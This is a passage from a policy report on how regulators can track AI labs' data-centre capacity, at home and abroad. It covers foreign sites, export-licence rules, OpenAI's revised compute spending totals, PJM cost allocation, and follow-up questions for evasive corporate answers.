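If demand stays at 10 GW and the lab cancels 1 GW at home, half of the foreign capacity is additional and half is a substitute. If the lab cancels nothing, all 2 GW is additional, but it pays for 1 GW that it doesn't currently need. It might reasonably keep that spare gigawatt, which would halve its shortage if demand later rose to 12 GW. Cancelling all 3 GW would leave it with only 8 GW.

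The rows on local users assume that the lab's forecast leaves them out, but some may be the lab's own customers and already counted in it. If the 10 GW includes 1 GW for people in the host country, the reserved half of the site meets part of that demand, and the lab again has 1 GW to spare. A foreign deal can also create new demand. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, OpenAI said the UAE deal would include free nationwide access to an enhanced version of ChatGPT. That would use compute without bringing in subscription revenue, so an overseer should ask whether the plan still stands and whether the forecast allows for it.

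If the lab cancels 1 GW at home and the foreign site then opens six months late, the lab will be short of compute for those six months, with 8 GW when it needs 10. A careful lab will keep both the 1 GW at home and the foreign site for a while, and an overseer should not mistake the overlap for a permanent increase.

Three kinds of evidence help to establish what caused a cancellation:

- Board papers may show the home plan shrinking on the date the foreign site appeared. If the lab had already decided to drop the home site, the foreign one did not replace it.
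- Some work cannot move. A lab can train a model in either country, but a British hospital may require its data to stay in Britain, so a site in Texas is no substitute.
- The chips may come from an existing order. If Nvidia sends 95,000 chips to Abu Dhabi that it would otherwise have sent to Ohio, the lab gains a building and power abroad but no extra chips.

### What an overseer at home can reach

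The lab itself remains subject to its home government's authority. A congressional subpoena to OpenAI can cover documents that the company controls abroad, including its copy of a foreign lease. An agency can also require a lab to disclose information about its foreign sites as a condition of receiving land or money at home.

Export licences are probably the most useful source on capacity in the UAE. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction when its chair or ranking member asks. A ranking member can therefore see G42's licence application, but could not subpoena OpenAI's lease in Ohio. The committee must keep the information confidential unless it decides that secrecy would harm the national interest.

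| What the overseer wants to know | What it can use at home | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab agreed to and why | The lab's contracts, board papers and forecast | Agreements between foreign partners that the lab never saw |
| Which chips are on the site | Export licence files and compliance reports | Sites in Norway or Britain, which usually need no such licence |
| Whether the site works | Satellite images and the lab's acceptance records | Inspection, unless the owner and host government consent |
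| Who would lose money | Filings by listed partners such as Oracle and Nvidia | The private accounts of G42 or Khazna |
| What the lab gave up at home | Termination notices and utility records | Little, because both parties are usually American |

The Commerce Department can extend its oversight abroad by making inspections a condition of an export licence, which G42 must agree to if it wants the chips. Once the chips have arrived, the department's threat to withhold the next shipment matters more, so an overseer should find out how many chips G42 is still waiting for.

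A stock market listing can also make a partner's finances public. Nscale has been planning to list in New York, Deccan Chronicle reported. Its prospectus should show how heavily it depends on Microsoft and Anthropic.

### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import the chips could often rent them in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security aims to align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

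The rule applies worldwide, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so it includes a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In guidance that May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already told exporters that they needed licences to send such chips to Chinese companies' units abroad.

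The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At 1.4 kW per chip, 760 H100s need about 1.1 MW, or roughly half a percent of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. With newer chips, the number would be lower still. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across data centres that they run as one system, because the rule counts those together.

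A landlord could cross the threshold without the lab's involvement. If OpenAI rented most of a campus and the owner leased a small hall to a Chinese company, an exporter aware of that lease would need a licence to supply the covered chips. A later change of customer can also trigger the rule. Labs therefore have good reason to ask landlords who else uses a site, and an overseer can ask to see the landlord's answer.

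Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19 and could still change the details. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster think some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

The rule also restores licence requirements for countries in several export-control groups, including the UAE's. It extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that chips will end up in China. Qualifying American companies are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the transaction. An American lab could therefore open a site in Malaysia without a licence, but the government should still receive a record of the chips.

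### Scrutiny in host countries

Overseers in the host country can often inspect things that American overseers cannot. Norway has required data-centre operators to register with its communications authority since 2025. The national grid operator, Statnett, also keeps a queue for connections. Fenstad found that Nscale had applied there for a 1 GW site in Helgeland, although, as in Texas, a place in the queue is weak evidence that a site will be built.

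In Britain, parliamentary committees can ask ministers what OpenAI promised in the memorandum and what the government offered in return. The National Audit Office could examine any public money spent preparing the sites. Those questions are more pressing during the pause, because other projects cannot use land or grid capacity that officials hold for Stargate UK.

Members of the European Parliament have focused on the secrecy of environmental data. The UAE's Federal National Council can question ministers, but it is an advisory body and only half its members are elected, so it is unlikely to press the president's brother hard on G42's finances.

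It is unclear whether any host legislature or auditor has asked to see a lab's demand forecast. They have reason to, since a host that reserves power for a lab bears part of the loss if the lab pauses its build-out. They could also divide the work with committees in Washington, for example by having a Norwegian regulator confirm what hardware a data center holds while a committee asks OpenAI why it needs that capacity.

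### Reasons to build abroad, and reasons not to

Power is the most practical reason to build abroad. Narvik has cheap hydropower and a cool climate, which reduces the energy needed for cooling. High electricity costs helped stop the British project, so even a site in a friendly country needs affordable power. Some customers also want their data processed under their own country's laws, and a local site may be the only way to serve them.

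Foreign money is also attractive. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation Future Trajectories* cites a projection of $6.7 trillion in worldwide data-centre spending by 2030 and argues for raising some of that money from Gulf allies. With Gulf financing, American lenders and electricity customers would bear less of the loss if a lab's forecast proved too high. The US government has a diplomatic motive too, because countries that build on American chips are less likely to adopt Chinese ones.

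The objections to building capacity abroad concern control. Chips abroad are easier to divert to an adversary, and the New Lines Institute proposes rules that adjust to how often and when diversions happen. Thieves might also copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without moving any chips. A host government that owns the site, supplies the power and invests in the lab could use all three as leverage in a dispute.

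OpenAI's Lehane made part of the case for domestic capacity in his May letter to Congress, arguing that national-security work needs compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". A site owned by G42 cannot meet that standard for the American government. He also wanted the United States to support allies that build on democratic AI, so he was not arguing against foreign sites in general.

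The balance of risk and benefit depends on what the lab plans to run at the site. A modest site in Norway that serves European customers carries little strategic risk, and losing it for a month would be a nuisance. A gigawatt site beside an air base that Iran has publicly targeted is a much weaker choice for training a lab's best model, however generous the financing. The case for the UAE site is considerably better if it mainly serves regional customers with models that the lab also runs elsewhere.

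### Notice before a foreign site opens

A lab should give its home regulator a confidential notice when it signs for a foreign site, and an updated one at least 90 days before the site opens. With a shorter period, a lab that had a 90-day exit clause, like Anthropic's with SpaceX, could give up home capacity before the regulator heard about its replacement. The notice should contain:

1. the address, and the names of the building's owner, the chips' owner, the operator and every funder or guarantor;
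2. the facility power, IT power, chip type and expected opening date of each phase;
3. the share that local users or other tenants will get, and whether the lab can reclaim it;
4. the export licences, their security conditions and any customers the November rule covers;
5. whether the lab will keep its most capable models there, and who could reach the weights;
6. which home contracts it expects to cancel or let lapse, and when;
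7. where the work would go if the site closed suddenly.

Much of this already appears in a licence application for the UAE, so the notice would add little work there. For a site in Norway or Britain, where the lab normally needs no American licence, the notice might be the only time it has to explain the site to anyone in the United States.

Labs will worry about leaks, and the worry is justified when a site is within range of Iranian missiles. The regulator could publish the country, approximate capacity and opening date of each site, but keep the address and security arrangements confidential. A lab still negotiating with several governments should not have to name them.

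## Recording changes and pursuing missing answers

Between November 2025 and September 2026, three different totals for OpenAI's future spending on compute became public. During the same months the company dropped an expansion in Texas and leased a much larger campus in Ohio. An overseer who kept only the latest figures could not tell whether OpenAI had cut its plans, expanded them or just described them differently.

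### A baseline and a change log

The overseer should first save the capacity register, the list of contracts and the lab's demand forecast as they stand on one date, with a unit, period and source for each figure. Nobody should edit this baseline afterwards. Every later change gets its own entry in a log, like this one for OpenAI's dropped expansion in Abilene.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old value | About 600 MW planned for OpenAI |
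| New value | Nothing for OpenAI; Microsoft has taken a 900 MW site there |
| Dates | When the plan changed (early 2026), and when the overseer learned of it |
| Cause | To confirm with OpenAI: lower demand, financing trouble or a better site elsewhere |
| Source | Press reports, until OpenAI or Oracle supplies a document |
| Costs already incurred | Land, design and power work, some of which Microsoft may reuse |
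| Who bears them | To confirm with OpenAI, Oracle and the developer, Crusoe |

The cost of a cancellation depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose a developer cancels after a utility has spent $80 million on a substation. If a new tenant can use $50 million of the equipment and the developer's deposit covers another $20 million, other customers pay the remaining $10 million. If the developer had cancelled before the utility ordered the equipment, those customers might have paid nothing.

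The grid operator PJM keeps a comparable record of projects connecting to its grid. In January 2026, PJM (2026) listed about 42.8 GW in its construction stage, but developers had suspended 9.8 GW of that, or 23%. PJM also records the reasons for milestone changes. Since 2023, permitting had caused 29% of the requests to change a milestone, and supply chains had caused 23%. Another 28% fell under "Other", which ranged from land ownership to construction delays. A category that large obscures too many of the reasons, so an overseer should use narrower ones. It should also add "change of definition" and "correction of an error" for entries where nothing physical changed.

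PJM (2026) collects quarterly updates on transmission projects using a standard template, and the companies responsible mark troubled projects as "Watch", "At Risk" or "Off Track". The same ratings would work for data centres if companies had to rate every project, because otherwise a blank could mean either that a site is on schedule or that nobody checked.

### Events that should trigger a new notice

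Quarterly updates are enough for small changes, but some events should require a notice within about 30 days. The thresholds here are suggestions.

| Event | Threshold | What the notice should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Change in capacity | 100 MW, or a quarter of a smaller site | Whether the capacity moved to another site |
| Delay | 90 days after the last reported opening date | The cause, and any payments that start anyway |
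| New funder or guarantor | $1 billion, or a tenth of the site's cost if that is less | The amount and what would trigger payment |
| Switch between building and leasing | Any | Yearly payments before and after |
| Move to another country | Any | Which domestic capacity it replaces |
| Cancellation | Any | Costs already incurred, and who pays them |
| New demand forecast | 20% more or less capacity in any year | Which assumptions changed |

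The 30 days should run from the day the lab's board approves a change or the lab signs it. An earlier deadline would reveal negotiations that may fail. If the lab could wait for a public announcement, a utility might order equipment for a site that the lab had already dropped.

Deutscher reported that OpenAI has promised to publish terms for each data centre in a "local compact", provide annual updates once construction is under way and name a contact for residents. That should help people who live near a site, but annual updates are too infrequent for a regulator because OpenAI's spending total changed twice in less than a year. A local document also would not cover a company-wide forecast.

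### Tracing OpenAI's $1.4 trillion

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, the company gave investors a figure of about $600 billion. *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026) described this as a plan to spend "as much as" that amount by 2030.

This looks like a cut of 57%, but the second figure covers about five years instead of eight. If OpenAI had meant to spend the $1.4 trillion evenly, the first five years would have cost

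$1.4 trillion × 5 ÷ 8 = $875 billion,

and the cut would be 31%. Even spending is unlikely, however, because most of the sites had yet to open. Suppose instead that spending rose steadily, so that the second year cost twice as much as the first and the eighth year eight times as much. The first five years would then account for 15 of 36 equal shares:

$1.4 trillion × 15 ÷ 36 ≈ $583 billion.

On that schedule, OpenAI had cut nothing. The two figures may also cover different costs. The $1.4 trillion seems to have included power and buildings, while the $600 billion may include only what OpenAI pays for compute.

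A July presentation raised OpenAI's compute total by 43%, from $600 billion to $856 billion, while its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Both changes are possible if OpenAI now expects more revenue or will pay some bills later. The increase is probably real if the July figure also runs to 2030 and counts the same costs. OpenAI announced its Ohio lease the following month, so the July figure may already include the lease.

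AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in November, about $550 billion of it with Oracle and Microsoft. The tally takes contracts at face value, including "up to" amounts, and most of OpenAI's have no disclosed cancellation terms, so the total is neither a minimum nor a forecast. It probably also omits the Ohio lease, because the rent is not public. OpenAI may already have written down a better figure in its draft prospectus, which it filed confidentially in June, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026).

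OpenAI's American plans have mostly grown, through new Stargate sites and the Ohio lease. The company has also relied more on leasing. In January 2025 it introduced Stargate as a new company that would invest $500 billion in building infrastructure for OpenAI, but in Ohio it will rent from SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank, an original Stargate partner.

Switching from building to leasing can lower a lab's spending total without reducing its capacity. A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build. If it opened in January 2029, a lab that built it would count the full $38 billion by the end of 2030, while a lab that rented it for $12.5 billion a year, including chips, would count only $25 billion. By the end of 2033, the renting lab would have paid $62.5 billion.

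Revenue figures can mislead in the same way. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A figure of roughly $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier. Cape Fear Advisors explains that Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI does not, so investors had scaled up OpenAI's figure to compare the two companies. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, although the lower figure did not mean that OpenAI had lost sales.

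| Item | Old value | New value | How to log it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending total, February 2026 | $1.4 trillion over eight years | Up to $600 billion by 2030 | Shorter period; any cut unproven |
| Spending total, July 2026 | $600 billion | $856 billion | Probable increase; confirm the period |
| Abilene expansion | About 600 MW | Nothing for OpenAI | Real cut at this site; ask where the capacity went |
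| Stargate's American sites, September 2025 to April 2026 | Nearly 7 GW | Over 9 GW | Probable increase, but two organisations did the counting |
| Ohio campus | Nothing | About 8 GW of IT power | New conditional commitment |
| Annualised revenue | About $70 billion | Nearly $50 billion | Change of definition |

When a lab reports a lower total, the overseer should ask which contract it ended, which site it dropped or how many megawatts it no longer expects to need before recording the change as a cut. If the lab can't identify any of these, the total is probably lower because it covers a different period or uses a different definition.

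### The Energy Department's request to PJM

The US Department of Energy wants PJM to keep this kind of history for large electricity users. The request concerns a one-off purchase of power supply, which PJM proposed to fill a 6,831 MW shortfall in its capacity auction for the year from June 2028. The contracts would last up to 15 years. In January 2026, the Trump administration and the governors of all 13 PJM states had called for an emergency auction.

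PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30, but federal regulators objected to how it would divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). FERC accepted most of the plan and suspended it for five months. In October, the Department of Energy intervened in the case. In *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), it urged PJM to use "accurate and transparent demand information" and to make large users pay for the power plants they need. Howland reported that the department also said in its filing that tracking what became of each project could help assign those costs.

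PJM submitted an amended plan on October 29. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) explains that local distribution utilities would report new large loads before bidding opens on March 1, 2027. PJM would then charge the companies that supply electricity to customers, based on growth in large loads between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/2029 forecast. The average price could not exceed $555 per megawatt per day. For a 1,000 MW campus, leaving aside the spare capacity that PJM also has to buy, the most a supplier could owe is

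1,000 × $555 × 365 ≈ $203 million a year.

If the developer cancelled the campus in 2028, the supplier would still owe this money, and leaving PJM's region would not release it. Without a record of individual projects, the supplier would probably spread the charge over its remaining customers. With such a record, a state commission could see that PJM had bought the power for that campus and make the developer pay, as long as the developer had signed a contract or tariff that allowed it. If the developer had instead cut the campus to 600 MW, it would owe about $81 million a year for the missing 400 MW. The log should also include the cause of each change, because a developer should not pay for a delay that the utility created.

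PJM's announcement of the amended plan does not mention tracking individual projects, although recent changes in its forecast are a good reason to do so. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at the bank Jefferies think PJM may need to buy as little as 630 MW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads. At the maximum price, that would reduce the yearly cost from about $1.4 billion to $128 million. The public needs to know which projects disappeared from the forecasts and whether they might come back.

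### The Senate inquiry

A change log depends on companies answering questions, and a recent Senate inquiry shows how they avoid doing so. In December 2025, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal asked technology companies whether data centres were raising other customers' bills. The senators worried about who would pay "especially if the A.I. boom ended", according to a news report reproduced by Warren's office (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Her office published the companies' first replies in January (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The companies promised to pay their "fair share" but did not explain how, according to Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026).

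The senators' final report came out in October. Popli (2026) first reported it for TIME in *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech’s Case for AI Data Centers*. According to InternetUA's summary of his article, the senators' offices studied Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix. Their staff requested information and interviewed company employees. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the seven, and the three offices had no subpoena power of their own.

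The senators found that developers emphasised construction jobs when they sought tax breaks, but several would not give full figures for permanent jobs. Those that answered reported about one permanent worker per megawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Senate probe accuses Big Tech of misleading public on AI data centers* notes that a 100 MW site, which uses about as much electricity as 100,000 homes, would therefore have only about 100 permanent jobs. The ratio comes from the few companies willing to answer, so it may not hold for the others.

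Even a rough cost per job helps in judging a tax break. The senators' report estimates that graphics chips make up about 39% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. At Epoch AI's average cost of $44 billion, the chips would cost about $17 billion, and exempting them from an assumed 6% sales tax would be worth about $1 billion. If the centre had 1,000 permanent workers, the exemption would come to roughly $1 million per job, not counting any exemption for replacement chips. A fair assessment would also count construction wages and other taxes. *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) argues that the public debate lacks crucial jobs data. Overseers can compare companies' claims with independent research like this.

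None of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for all new power infrastructure that would not be needed without its data centres. They offered to cover the direct cost of serving their sites and argued that other customers could benefit from new plants and lines. That argument has some merit, since a line can serve a town as well as a data centre, but it doesn't establish how much of the line's capacity the town needs. In Louisiana, analysts linked the utility Entergy's plan to buy a power plant mainly to Meta's $50 billion data centre. They expected the purchase to add $8 to $13 to an average monthly bill. Meta denied that its project was responsible.

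Microsoft told the senators that it would stop asking local governments for nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), and Amazon announced a similar policy, but Google and Meta would not give them up. The headline of Warren's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, was that data-centre companies "Will Continue Using NDAs". An overseer should log each company's reply separately, because a single verdict on the industry removes the reward for changing policy.

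Another Democrat, Representative Jamie Raskin, had already written to Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle in September asking for details of the agreements themselves, according to Political Wire's *Jamie Raskin Probes Secret AI Data Center Deals* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so the committees they will control from January could seek the missing answers by subpoena.

### Evasive answers and follow-up questions

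After the election, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would keep expanding in the United States to get "the compute we need" (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). That answer is normal in an interview but would be useless to a regulator, because it includes no site, amount or date. Other common answers have similar gaps.

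| Answer | Follow-up question |
|---|---|
| A total without sites | How many megawatts are at each address, and how many have no address yet? |
| A target without a date | When will the first and last phases open, and what was the previous date? |
| A maximum, such as "up to 5 GW" | What is the minimum, and who decides whether to go above it? |
| A new total that replaces an old one | Which contracts, years and types of cost are in one total but not the other? |
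| "We pay our fair share" | Which plants and lines does this cover, and who pays for the rest? |
| Construction jobs instead of permanent ones | How many people work at your existing sites, including contractors, a year after opening? |
| "The project is on track" | Which milestones have you met since the last update, and which have you moved? |
| "Ask our landlord" | What does your contract let you find out, and will you authorise the landlord to answer? |
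| "All of this is confidential" | Which lines are confidential, what harm would disclosure cause, and until when? |

The overseer should log every question as answered, partly answered, refused or ignored, and publish the log. For each gap, it should set a date for trying another source, such as a utility or a state tax office. Some incomplete answers are honest, because a lab may not know how many people its landlord employs, or when a site will open if the utility hasn't set a date. The lab can then name whoever does know, or say when it expects to find out.

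### When secrecy is justified

A lab has a good case for confidentiality when disclosure would cause a specific harm, as with chip prices or the electrical layout of a campus. It has a weak case for withholding the number of jobs promised in return for a tax break, or the cause of a delay that other customers will pay for.

The "narrow protections" that OpenAI reserved in its pledge on nondisclosure agreements would also be a reasonable standard for answering regulators. But the exception for "competitively sensitive" material could cover almost anything unless the lab has to explain what harm disclosure would cause. The lab should claim the exception line by line and give each claim an expiry date, such as the day it completes a land purchase.

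A company that has already shared a forecast with investors under a confidentiality agreement will find it hard to argue that a regulator bound by similar rules cannot see it, though sharing it does not oblige the company to publish it. OpenAI put its $856 billion figure in a presentation and had given investors the earlier total.

A closed session suits questions of judgement, such as why a lab lowered its forecast, because staff can press for reasons. Afterwards, the overseer should publish the date, the topics and a list of questions the lab did not answer. For contracts, a redacted copy is usually better. At least one member of the overseer's staff should read the full version to check that the lab has blacked out only what it claimed. The lab can often replace a redacted figure with a range, which is more useful to the public than no figure.

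An independent auditor is the best choice when the public needs a result but not the data behind it. The overseer should choose the auditor, even if the lab pays, and the auditor should disclose anything the lab withheld. An auditor could, for instance, reconcile OpenAI's $1.4 trillion with its $856 billion without naming a single supplier. The published result might look like this, with invented amounts for the steps in between:

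| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total in November 2025 | $1,400 billion |
| Payments due after 2030 | −$500 billion |
| Costs that the new total leaves out | −$150 billion |
| Cancelled contracts and dropped sites | −$60 billion |
| New contracts | +$166 billion |
| Total in July 2026 | $856 billion |

In this example the total falls by $544 billion, but OpenAI has cancelled only $60 billion of its plans and has added more than it cancelled.
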